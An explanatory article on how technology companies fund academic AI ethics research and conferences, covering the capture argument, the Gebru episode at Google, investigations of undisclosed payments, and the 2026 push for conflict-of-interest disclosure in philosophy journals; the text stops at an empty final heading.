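# Corporate funding of academic AI ethics research and conferences, and its effect on the debate

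## How company money reaches AI ethics research

AI ethics research is academic work by computer scientists, legal scholars, social scientists and philosophers on the harms, fairness, accountability and proper use of artificial intelligence systems. Some measure whether a program that screens job applicants treats men and women alike; others ask whether employers should use such programs at all. Large technology companies make many of the systems under study and pay for part of the research. A researcher has an industry tie if a company with a stake in the work has ever funded, employed or collaborated with him or her.

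Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers vet full papers much as journal reviewers do in other fields. The two conferences that specialise in AI ethics are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, or FAT* in its first years) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). ACM is a learned society for computing, and AAAI is one for artificial intelligence. Academics help run both conferences. The philosopher Seth Lazar, for example, co-chaired FAccT in 2022 and the AIES programme in 2021, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Seth Lazar*. Large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS also host workshops on ethics and fairness alongside their technical sessions. Philosophers also write for their own journals, and the general science journals *Nature* and *Science* publish short position papers on AI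 and society.

Companies fund AI ethics research in several ways. These differ in who chooses the topic, who may read a draft before publication, and how easily an outsider can find out about the payment.

### Research grants

A grant pays for a specified project. From 2020, Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research, jointly funded a programme on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, an NSF official said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

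NSF and Amazon set the range of topics together. NSF's call for proposals (2021) listed transparency, explainability, accountability and the detection of bias, among others. It required every project to show "computational innovation" and to have a lead researcher with computer science expertise. A legal scholar without that expertise could not have led a project on whether a city should buy face recognition at all. Amazon had no vote on which proposals to fund. NSF committed to running the peer review alone and giving Amazon only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and the number in each rating category.

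Amazon's role grew after NSF picked the winners. It paid its share through a separate agreement, either a contract or a gift, and could ask for reports, calls and site visits. Its staff could advise a project if the researchers asked. NSF told awardees to keep non-public information out of everything they sent to Amazon, which should have covered unpublished drafts. Awardees had to release their code under an open licence, publish their results promptly and acknowledge both funders in their papers.

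So a reader of one of these papers should learn that Amazon helped pay for it, but the amount is harder to find. The public award listings include only the government's portion of each budget, according to a note in NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. For the 2022 round, Amazon Science announced 13 projects and a combined total of up to $9.5 million.

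A grant from a company acting alone can leave less of a public record. Duke University's public entry for *Making Moral AI*, a research grant from OpenAI, lists only the title, the funder and the dates, July 2022 to June 2026. It omits the amount, who chose the topic and who may read drafts. According to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, OpenAI's support for work on moral AI at Duke was $1 million over three years, ending in 2025. ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality* traced the news to a US tax filing that TechCrunch had found. The end dates do not match, so the press and the university may be describing different awards. In addition, heise online relayed a report that the lead researcher, the ethicist Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, had said he was not allowed to discuss the work, whereas ForkLog wrote only that he declined to comment on its progress.

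Company money may also reach researchers through a university. Deep Tech at Duke used a partnership with OpenAI to fund four projects on AI in scientific research, and Sinnott-Armstrong was on one of the teams. Readers could easily mistake such work for university-funded research unless the researchers name OpenAI in their papers.

Many researchers name their funders. Seth Lazar's page on his laboratory's website (MINT Lab, *Seth Lazar*) lists Google and OpenAI among the funders of his projects, but not the amounts they gave. Publishing amounts is not difficult; the Sloan Foundation (2025), a private charity, for example, posts the amount, purpose and lead investigator of its grants, including $400,000 to Northeastern University for two programmes that train early-career philosophers and social scientists.

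### Gifts and institutes

An unrestricted gift comes without a specified project. In January 2019, Facebook committed $7.5 million over five years to a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (Quiñonero Candela, 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*). The university called the money a "financial gift" that Facebook had given "without further specifications". The institute had only this five-year grant and was looking for other backers. People often call such centres endowed, though an endowment is capital whose income supports an institute indefinitely.

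Formally, the researchers chose the topics. Christoph Lütge, the professor of business ethics who led the institute, said in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that written statements left him "entirely free" to spend the money on any research, and that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. Quiñonero Candela, then a director of machine learning at Facebook, also left the institute to identify its research questions, but added that the company looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". Facebook's comments would not amount to a veto, but researchers would receive them while deciding what to study, before any right to read drafts would take effect.

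The contract for Facebook's gift was not public, although the size of the gift was known from the first day. In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the contract's wording. The science ministry replied that it did not have the exact text, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). The ministry nevertheless ruled out any influence by Facebook, relying on what it had been told by the university that received the gift.

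### Fellowships, consulting and joint posts

Some payments support a person more than a project. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) counted doctoral fellowships, postdoctoral posts, internships and consulting among these in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a study of large technology companies' ties to universities. The student and supervisor normally choose a fellowship's topic, and the company has no obvious occasion to read drafts. The fellowship usually appears as a line on a CV. Abdalla and Abdalla collected their data from researchers' websites and had to mark many people's funding as unknown.

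Part of the Munich money went to junior researchers. Lütge planned to hire doctoral and postdoctoral staff on temporary contracts instead of creating permanent chairs. He argued that this reduced the pressure to win repeat funding, and therefore the pressure to avoid annoying Facebook. That argument works for the institute, but less well for a doctoral student whose contract is about to end and who may see Facebook as a future employer.

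Companies pay scholars to work as consultants on tasks the company sets. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI*, OpenAI paid Nathan C. Walker, who works at the lab, between April 2024 and July 2025 to help make its models safe and accurate in areas such as First Amendment law and human rights. Walker reported the work to the university's conflict-of-interest office, and the lab disclosed the role publicly but not the fee. Other consultants have described similar work in the comments under Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026). Samuel Elgin, for example, gives a company's model moral dilemmas, challenges the weak points in its answers and reports on how well it reasoned.

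Some scholars work for a company while keeping a university post. David Kinney, who also wrote at Daily Nous, was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while employed at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher on leave from the University of Texas, announced in 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its models and would continue teaching at New York University. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported that the founding staff of Anthropic's new research institute include an economics professor on leave and a resident fellow at Yale Law School. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor said in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) that such ties between philosophers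 and companies have multiplied in the past five years.

A company is most likely to read drafts of research when it employs one of the researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite press reports on internal Google documents from 2020 that required the company's scientists to consult policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain topics. Managers told some of the scientists to "strike a positive tone". A university researcher who writes a paper with a Google employee may therefore also be subject to Google's review, even if Google pays the researcher nothing. However, a company affiliation printed under an author's name is one of the most visible industry ties, while a past job isn't visible unless the author mentions it.

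### Computing, data and access

Research on the largest AI systems needs computing power that few universities can afford. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's NextGenAI programme would give academics at 15 institutions $50 million in funding, computing and credits for prepaid use of its models. Anthropic gave the University of Toronto $1 million in credits for its Claude models, which the university's Data Sciences Institute is responsible for distributing (*DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*). Both gifts support research in general, which can include ethics.

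Credits restrict the choice of topic only loosely. Data and internal access restrict it more, because a company can refuse them to a project it dislikes. Abdalla and Abdalla, sharp critics of company funding, concede that critical work on systems protected as trade secrets is nearly impossible unless the companies let researchers in. A scholar who wants to examine such a system closely may therefore have to accept an industry tie. Abdalla and Abdalla propose legislation that would force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics.

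### Conference sponsorship

Corporate sponsorship pays for a conference rather than for individual papers. For *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a researcher at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, reviewed the websites of 25 leading computer science conferences for 2019 to 2021. Top sponsors often gave more than $50,000. At the 2021 edition of CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, that sum bought 34 benefits. Top sponsors at the conferences reviewed could expect benefits such as private meeting rooms, advertising and access to databases of attendees looking for work. None of the benefits the article describes gives sponsors a say in which papers a conference accepts.

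Conferences, including FAccT, generally publish their sponsors' names but do not consistently publish what each sponsor paid. A "platinum" sponsor of one 2021 database conference might have given anything from $16,000 to $31,999. People also disagree about how much conferences depend on this money. In a reply to the Princeton post, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wrote that registration fees covered the core costs of every conference he had worked on, and that company money went to extras the organisers could do without, such as student travel. If that is true of conferences generally, a sponsor's threat to withdraw would put little pressure on the organisers, though losing the money would still affect students.

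### Conflict of interest, disclosure and two kinds of bias

A person has a conflict of interest when their job requires judgement on behalf of others and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, take this definition from the literature on professional ethics and stress that it does not imply that the person acts on the interest. For example, a judge whose brother is a party to a case has a conflict even if the ruling is fair. Saying that a researcher has a conflict of interest is therefore not an accusation of misconduct.

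People disagree about what counts as a conflict of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg hold that any academic with a company affiliation has one by definition. The Rutgers lab states that Walker's paid work for OpenAI was unrelated to his university duties and created no conflict with the lab's research. Both positions can be reasonable, because a university office assesses whether a particular job interferes with particular duties.

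Disclosure is a public statement of an author's relevant funding and industry ties, usually in the paper itself. A report to a university office, such as Walker's, does not by itself inform a paper's readers. Requirements also vary by venue. *Science* asks authors to declare their conflicts of interest, while the main association for research on language processing did not require a statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote.

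The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach results that favour the sponsor. The evidence for it comes from fields other than AI ethics. Bosten and Kleinberg note that medical studies with drug company support tend to favour the company's products. A review of nutrition research found a similar pattern in studies funded by food and drink companies.

Agenda bias occurs when funding changes which questions a field studies without changing the individual results. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender give the example of companies that fund research on the role of exercise in health, which draws attention away from soda.

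Suppose a company that sells face recognition software pays ten laboratories to study it. If their tests find lower error rates than independent tests of the same product, that is a funding effect, and someone can expose it by repeating the tests. Now suppose all ten laboratories report the error rates correctly, but without the company's money five of them would have asked whether the police should use the software at all. This is agenda bias, and repeating the tests would not reveal it because the reported results are correct.

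### Four views of the money

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money has captured the field, so that research meant to examine the companies now serves them. O'Connor and Callender see disclosure as the missing safeguard and want journals to require it, whether or not capture has occurred. Lütge and other defenders of partnership answer that companies can pay for useful work that might not happen otherwise, and that the risks are worth taking if researchers keep their independence. Others think that other pressures, including academics' own political and professional commitments, bias the field more than company money does.

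## The view that company money has captured the field

The brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made the fullest case that corporations have captured the field of AI ethics, which now serves the companies it should be examining. They begin by imagining a conference where more than 10,000 health policy researchers discuss the harms of smoking, among other topics, and tobacco companies have funded many of the speakers. "Imagine if the conference itself was largely funded by Big Tobacco," they write. Most people in public health would find this unthinkable today. The brothers argue that machine learning researchers tolerate the equivalent, and that many see no problem with it.

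### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla's argument has three premises. The first is that tobacco companies funded universities to look socially responsible, influence what universities did, steer scientists' research questions, and find academics who could be useful to them. The second is that large technology companies act in similar ways. The third is that industry funding distorts research through the incentives it creates, whether or not anyone intends it to. If all three are true, we should expect AI ethics to suffer much as research on smoking did. The third premise matters most, because Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academia.

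The brothers cite the Council for Tobacco Research, an industry body, as an example of how tobacco companies used research to look responsible. In 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 resulting papers. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. At a liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools it had supported. The brothers' example from technology is Google's publicity about its papers on responsible AI, which numbered more than 200 by 2020. But Google's own researchers produced those papers, so this is an example of a company using research to improve its image, which is not quite the same as using a university's reputation.

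The tobacco example of corporate influence over universities is clearer than the technology one. After law students at the University of Toronto helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from the law faculty's annual conference. The technology example is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry and has largely kept quiet about ethical issues involving its funders. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the funders are not necessarily the reason for its silence.

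Tobacco companies steered research questions through their grants. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. The brothers' main example from technology is Google's instruction to some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were company employees. For university researchers, the brothers rely on an inference. More than half of the AI ethics professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, and they argue that a professor who needs grants will tend to move towards questions that companies like, even if no company ever rejects a proposal.

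The paper takes its title from the search for useful academics. In the Whitecoat Project, the tobacco company Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous industry ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The paper's technology example is Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who took advice from Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. The Schmidt example is weak evidence on its own, since any foundation might ask an expert whom to fund.

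Abdalla and Abdalla concede two large limits to the comparison with tobacco companies. First, years of litigation forced the tobacco companies' internal documents into the open, so outsiders know why those companies paid scientists. Nothing similar has happened to technology companies, and outsiders can usually see only that a payment took place, and often not even that. Second, the harms differ. The brothers grant that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy. Often the company only supplies a tool, such as face recognition, that the police or the army then use.

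The difference in harms also makes bias harder to detect. There is a correct answer to whether smoking causes lung cancer, so one can check whether sponsored studies missed it, but whether the police should use face recognition depends partly on values. A company-funded ethicist who prefers regulation to a ban may have absorbed the sponsor's outlook, or may hold a reasonable view that many unfunded people share.

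The tobacco history is also in tension with the claim that intent does not matter. The tobacco files record lawyers vetting grants and executives recruiting witnesses, which makes them excellent evidence of the effects of money when managers use it to mislead, but much poorer evidence of its effects when nobody intends to. Medicine better supports the premise about incentives, because the funding effect there runs through a great many ordinary studies, and it is hard to believe that each had a covert plan behind it.

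Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly for its shock value. Colleagues who read early drafts had told them that peer review was protection enough, and the brothers wanted them to see that public health had peer review too. Some researchers welcomed the comparison, but academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to an interview with Mohamed Abdalla in the New Statesman.

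### Regulation, computing power and the choice of problems

Other writers reach the same conclusion without the comparison to tobacco. Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group at MIT and left in August 2019, just after Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argues that companies promoted AI ethics to avoid legal restrictions. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or even ban it. Companies can accept principles and adjustments, but a ban would stop their sales. Research on making face recognition less biased therefore suits a company that wants to keep selling it. Four US cities passed bans on face recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington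 state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and that the Media Lab later joined. In 2018 the partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a Californian bill that expanded the use of risk scores, which are computer predictions that courts use to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use the scores at all, but the partnership's draft listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Ito complained about the group in private, saying they "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member. After the criticism, the staff added that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention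 without an individual hearing.

This is good evidence that an industry group softened academic criticism, but weaker evidence of a commercial motive because, as Ochigame points out, none of the large companies in the partnership sold such scores. The Media Lab's ethics money also did not come mainly from companies. Two technology investors, one of whom sat on Microsoft's board, gave most of the $27 million fund that the lab shared with Harvard. Ochigame also claims that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the companies' agenda, but gives no count, and allows that some of the research is useful and nuanced.

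The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He called the practice "ethics washing" and urged universities to take the debate out of the industry's hands.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argues that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies control. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies whether or not they accept a research grant. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American scientists studied and punished some who dissented. She adds that companies neutralise criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". Many of these, in her view, are AI ethics institutions that treat the spread of AI as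 inevitable.

If Whittaker is right, refusing company grants would not make the field independent, since researchers would still need the companies' machines and models. Replacing corporate funds with government ones does not guarantee independence either, since the military money in her Cold War example was public.

Some people who hold the capture view add that companies can set the agenda without paying anyone. When a company releases a flawed product, ethicists rush to measure the flaw and propose repairs. This work is useful and necessary, but ethicists who spend ten years on it are working on problems that the company's products created, in terms that engineers can act on, and have less time to ask who gains power from the product or whether anyone needs it. This argument is difficult to test, because a field that studies AI will study the AI that exists, whether or not companies fund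 it.

In October 2025, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues made the same case about research on social media, search engines and AI in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They argue that industry manipulation of this research is already well under way. Unlike most earlier industries, technology companies also own the data that outsiders would need to detect a harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues ask readers to imagine that only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

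Most of their examples come from social media. In one project that gave academics access to Meta's data, the two academic leads already had ties to the company, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". An ethicist who needs a company's internal data would face similar conditions, though the project is not direct evidence about AI ethics. Other papers extend the capture argument to neighbouring communities, including *Capital and CHI* (2025) for research on how people use computers and *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, by Young, Katell and Krafft, for FAccT.

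### Google and its own researchers in 2020

An episode inside Google did the most to spread the capture view. In 2020 the company introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", as Reuters reported in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The topics included the oil industry, China, religion, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

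Reuters saw a draft of a paper on recommendation systems, which YouTube and similar services use to choose what to show each viewer. The draft included concerns that the systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version says instead that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The manager who asked for a positive tone added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". A second paper reported that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Google published it only after the authors had removed a discussion of the legal risks. Repeating the experiment would not have revealed that removal. Google declined to comment on the Reuters story.

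In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left the company after a dispute over a paper on large language models. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the abusive language in their training data, how easily people could use them to deceive, and the research effort they drew away from other approaches. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' emails. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. By her account, a senior manager then ordered her to retract it within about a week. She wrote that Google would let her hear the objections only if her manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and would not tell her who had written them.

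Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before the conference deadline, though the company required two weeks. He said the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

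The two accounts of the timing are compatible, since Gebru could have announced the project early and submitted the finished paper late. Dean's complaint about missing literature is less convincing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias. A Google researcher in Montreal also said that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that in February 2021 Google's research executives promised staff a revised review process, including a questionnaire to assess each project's risks.

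All of this concerns employees. Google could order Gebru to withdraw a paper because it employed her, but it has no such power over a professor who holds one of its grants. Emily Bender, a co-author of the paper and a tenured linguist at the University of Washington, gave the draft to the press and spoke under her own name, but asked to keep the Google co-authors anonymous for fear of repercussions. The episode still matters to universities indirectly, because academics write papers with company researchers. Bender worried about a chilling effect on a field in which many of the leading experts work for companies. The episode also shows what kind of research about itself one large funder of academic work wanted to avoid.

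### Investigations of undisclosed payments

Evidence about payments to academics comes mostly from campaigners and journalists. In July 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, published the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, which listed 329 papers from 2005 to 2017 that Google had funded "in some way". The papers covered competition law, copyright, privacy and other policy matters, so the report is evidence about technology policy research rather than AI ethics. The number of papers on competition peaked in 2012, while US and European regulators were investigating the company. On the day the report was published, *Paying Professors* (Mullins and Nicas, 2017), in the Wall Street Journal, described payments of $5,000 to $400,000 and a "wish list" of topics.

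The report's headline figure, that 66% of the papers did not acknowledge Google's money, depends heavily on counting indirect funding. In 150 of the 329 papers, the author had received nothing directly from Google but worked for or had links to an organisation it funded. Of the 179 papers with direct funding, the report's own table shows that 85, or 47%, had no acknowledgement. The text gives 26% because it divides those 85 papers by all 329. Non-disclosure among people Google had paid was therefore less common than the 66% figure suggests, but more common than 26%.

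Google replied in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* that the report was "highly misleading" because it attributed to Google any work supported by an organisation that Google belonged to or had ever donated to. Google also questioned the motives of the Campaign for Accountability, which Google's rival Oracle helped to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla point out the irony of Google treating a study as suspect because of who had paid for it.

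Several of the scholars objected too. Annemarie Bridy, a law professor, was listed because of an unpaid affiliation with a Stanford centre that Google supported. Aaron Perzanowski was listed because of a co-author, and said he had "never received a penny from Google". In *Academics on Google's payroll?*, Bridy and Perzanowski (2017) wrote that the study was pitched as exposing the corruption of universities. Barbara van Schewick, also at Stanford, was listed because her centre had received $2 million from Google. Stanford replied that none of the centre's resources paid for her work.

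The campaign responded within days in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It removed Bridy's papers but kept van Schewick's, arguing that a dollar from Google frees a dollar elsewhere in the university's budget. It corrected the entries of two authors who had disclosed their funding. It also kept Perzanowski's joint papers, but stressed that the entries referred to his co-author. The campaign had excluded technical papers, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, joked that he felt left out: "I don't know a single computer scientist who *isn't* funded by Google".

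The corrections show how easily a public list can embarrass people who have done nothing wrong. But they do not refute the finding that most or all of the 85 papers had authors who took money directly and did not acknowledge it.

Two investigations by the New Statesman, a British magazine, deal more directly with AI ethics. The New Statesman (2019) reported that Google and DeepMind, a British AI company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had supported work at the Oxford Internet Institute on the ethics of AI, the civic responsibilities of technology companies and the auditing of automated decisions. Abdalla and Abdalla use the magazine's reporting to make a stronger charge, that some academics received industry funding after publishing views that suited the industry, and then published more papers with similar views without disclosing the funding. Even if the charge is correct, the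 money came after the views. This would be industrial selection, in which a company supports people who already suit it, and would not show that anyone changed their mind for money.

The second investigation, *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021), puts Google's support for academics working on issues close to its business at tens of millions of pounds. The sum shows how much European institutes have to lose, but it is not by itself evidence about what they publish.

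More recently, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) alleged that an article calling for AI policy to rest on evidence did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and a co-founder of the data company Databricks. People in the industry would recognise their names, but a legislator reading the article might not.

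These sources repeat some of the same incidents, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Abdalla and Abdalla take the story about Schmidt's foundation from Ochigame, the instruction about tone from Reuters, and the account of undisclosed funding from the New Statesman and the Campaign for Accountability.

### The case for sequestration

Abdalla and Abdalla ask every researcher to post complete funding information and past affiliations online, but they regard disclosure as a first step. In public health, they write, a disclosure merely indicates that a problem exists. They prefer sequestration, which means ending or sharply cutting financial ties between companies and researchers.

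The brothers believe that most researchers are honest, but that years of friendly contact and shared assumptions change what they find interesting or reasonable. Exposure might stop companies from bribing academics to falsify results, but an honest researcher can disclose a grant and still not notice this gradual change. Readers cannot fully correct for it either, because they cannot learn from a funding statement which studies a laboratory never began. The Tech Transparency Project mentions academics who worry that fuller disclosure only shifts the risk onto the reader.

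The brothers suggest separating AI ethics from computer science departments, so that companies could go on paying for technical work while those who study the effects of the companies' products remain financially independent. They also ask whether companies should fund national funding bodies or whole departments instead of individuals. Mohamed Abdalla told the New Statesman that a central body could manage industry money for elite universities. He doubted that this would happen, because the first university to refuse direct funding would lose money to the rest, and because many senior computer scientists have close ties to industry.

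A central body would break the personal link between a company and a professor, but the company might still influence which topics are studied. Amazon had no vote on the proposals in its joint programme with the US National Science Foundation, but the two chose the range of topics together. To prevent such influence, the central body would have to choose the topics itself, which might make companies less willing to pay.

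It is also unclear how strict sequestration should be. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google and that part of his funding came from the Vector Institute, which got a third of its money from industry. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or indirect tie would have excluded him, along with some of the people who know the companies best.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree with much of the brothers' diagnosis but reject "an absolute firewall" between industry and academia. They argue that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and brings their findings into products. They would rather have journals require authors, reviewers and editors to disclose all their industry ties, and retract papers whose authors conceal them.

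## The view that disclosure should come first

In July 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, extended the demand for disclosure to their own discipline in an open letter to philosophy journals. O'Connor had worked with Bak-Coleman on the paper that rejected a complete firewall between industry and academia.

O'Connor and Callender's case for the letter needs only two premises, that companies have an interest in what AI ethics research concludes and that philosophy has hardly any customs for telling readers about that interest. These premises are weaker than the claim that companies have captured the field, which some people fear and which O'Connor and Callender wrote at Daily Nous "may or may not be right". Someone could therefore accept both premises and sign the letter even if they found the tobacco comparison overblown.

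### The open letter

O'Connor and Callender propose that all philosophy journals require authors to disclose, at submission, any potential conflict of interest that reasonably appears to relate to the research. The longest published extract, in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications*, lists financial conflicts including employment, consulting, grants and personal investments. It also lists non-financial ones, including current or former affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Free access matters in AI because it can help a philosopher a good deal without appearing in a funding statement.

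O'Connor and Callender also want authors to add disclosures to papers they have already published, and journals to correct or retract papers whose authors failed to disclose. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar (2026) accepts the central proposal but thinks these additions go too far, because retroactive disclosure applies a norm that was not in force when the work was submitted, and a correction may be enough where O'Connor and Callender would allow a retraction. He has a point about retraction, at least in philosophy, since an undisclosed contract does not make a valid argument invalid or a true premise false, and a correction gives readers the missing information. His objection to retroactive disclosure is weaker, because adding a disclosure later need not imply that the author broke a rule.

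About 170 people had signed the letter by the time O'Connor and Callender posted at Daily Nous. Brian Leiter, the philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, also supported it. Patrick Lin, who works on the ethics of technology and described himself as "squarely in the population this letter has in view", said in a comment on the post that he had signed. *Science* reported on the letter within days. According to UC Irvine, O'Connor told the magazine that relationships between philosophers and industry can become "a slippery slope".

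One leading journal, The Journal of Philosophy, has since changed its rules. An editor there replied under the Daily Nous post that the journal would consider the letter before it reopened for submissions the next month. The guidelines it issued for the reopening on 17 August 2026 require a separate title page with a statement of any funding received and another on potential conflicts of interest. The journal's *Memo to Authors* (2024) required neither. The timing suggests that the letter had some influence, though the journal has not given a reason for the change. The new guidelines don't define a conflict of interest, set a period that authors must cover, or promise to print the statements with the article.

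### What to disclose, and what comes next

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosing it, but he was worried by O'Connor and Callender's remark that disclosure was "likely not the last" step philosophy would need. Their historical examples included universities that refused tobacco money and journals that stopped reviewing tobacco-funded papers, and Greco asked whether they wanted the same for AI. Callender answered that they were "just advocating for transparency, not disassociation", although he thinks dissociation is right in special cases such as tobacco. He also described measures between the two. The University of California may accept tobacco money, but an offer triggers a special review. A university could also reform the committees that vet gifts, or set up a board to review gifts much as ethics boards review research on human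 subjects.

Kumar asked Callender whether he considered the big AI companies less harmful than tobacco or oil companies and, if not, why he would not break with them too. The question is fair because the tobacco history can support two conclusions. It shows that funding can distort research without fraud, which is a reason to disclose, but the industry's product also killed millions, which is a reason to stay away. O'Connor and Callender use the history mainly to argue for disclosure, though they add in the letter that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure". Kumar fears that some colleagues will use funding declarations to shun the philosophers who make them. He also thinks that academics' hostility to AI skews the literature far more than company money does.

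Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden of disclosure. The US National Science Foundation already asks researchers about their collaborations and affiliations, and each one adds an entry to a form. He wondered whether an author should declare a trip to an AI conference if the organisers paid only for travel, and doubted he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips in the past 20 years. O'Connor replied that inconvenience should not stop philosophers from exposing attempts to influence the discipline, and that professors in California must already disclose such gifts. Lin, also a professor in California, understood the rules to apply only to staff who make decisions for the university, or to trips that are part of a research grant.

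Callender pointed out that drug companies used to fly doctors to Paris and the Bahamas, and that the medical profession later wrote rules to deal with this. If AI ethics conferences were all lavish events in Hawaii, open only to people who had never advocated regulation, he would regard an invitation as a perk. That seems a sensible test, but it requires someone to judge each trip, which is what Lin wanted to avoid. Some publishers already expect researchers to disclose travel support, and the model statement in Springer's *Competing Interests* includes it.

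Another commenter, J. P. Loo, suggested that each author keep a single public register of interests and refer readers to it from every paper. This would answer much of Lin's complaint, since the author would enter each trip only once. It would also keep the disclosures for old papers up to date without editing the papers. A register would not remove Lin's other concern, that people might use the information unfairly. He may have reason to worry, since campaigners put Annemarie Bridy on a list of Google-funded academics because of an unpaid affiliation.

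Lin also asked where the demand for disclosure would stop. A scholar's religion or politics can lead to motivated reasoning too, so one could argue for disclosing voting records. O'Connor answered that industry is different because companies often enter academia to protect a dangerous product, and systematically push research away from public health. Lin replied that people could say much the same of some churches and political parties.

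Several publishers already ask for disclosure of more than financial interests. In February 2018, *Nature* journals extended their rules to non-financial interests, including unpaid membership of some outside organisations, according to The Publication Plan's *Nature journals ask for disclosure of non financial conflicts of interest* (2018). Lin noted that *Science* asks about personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. Cambridge University Press' *Competing interests and funding* counts ideological, political and religious interests as competing interests.

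There is still a practical reason to put payments first. An author's convictions usually show in the paper. A philosopher who argues that face recognition threatens civil liberties has told readers what she cares about. But if a philosopher who defends it has a contract with the vendor, readers can't infer that from the argument.

### The rules that venues already have

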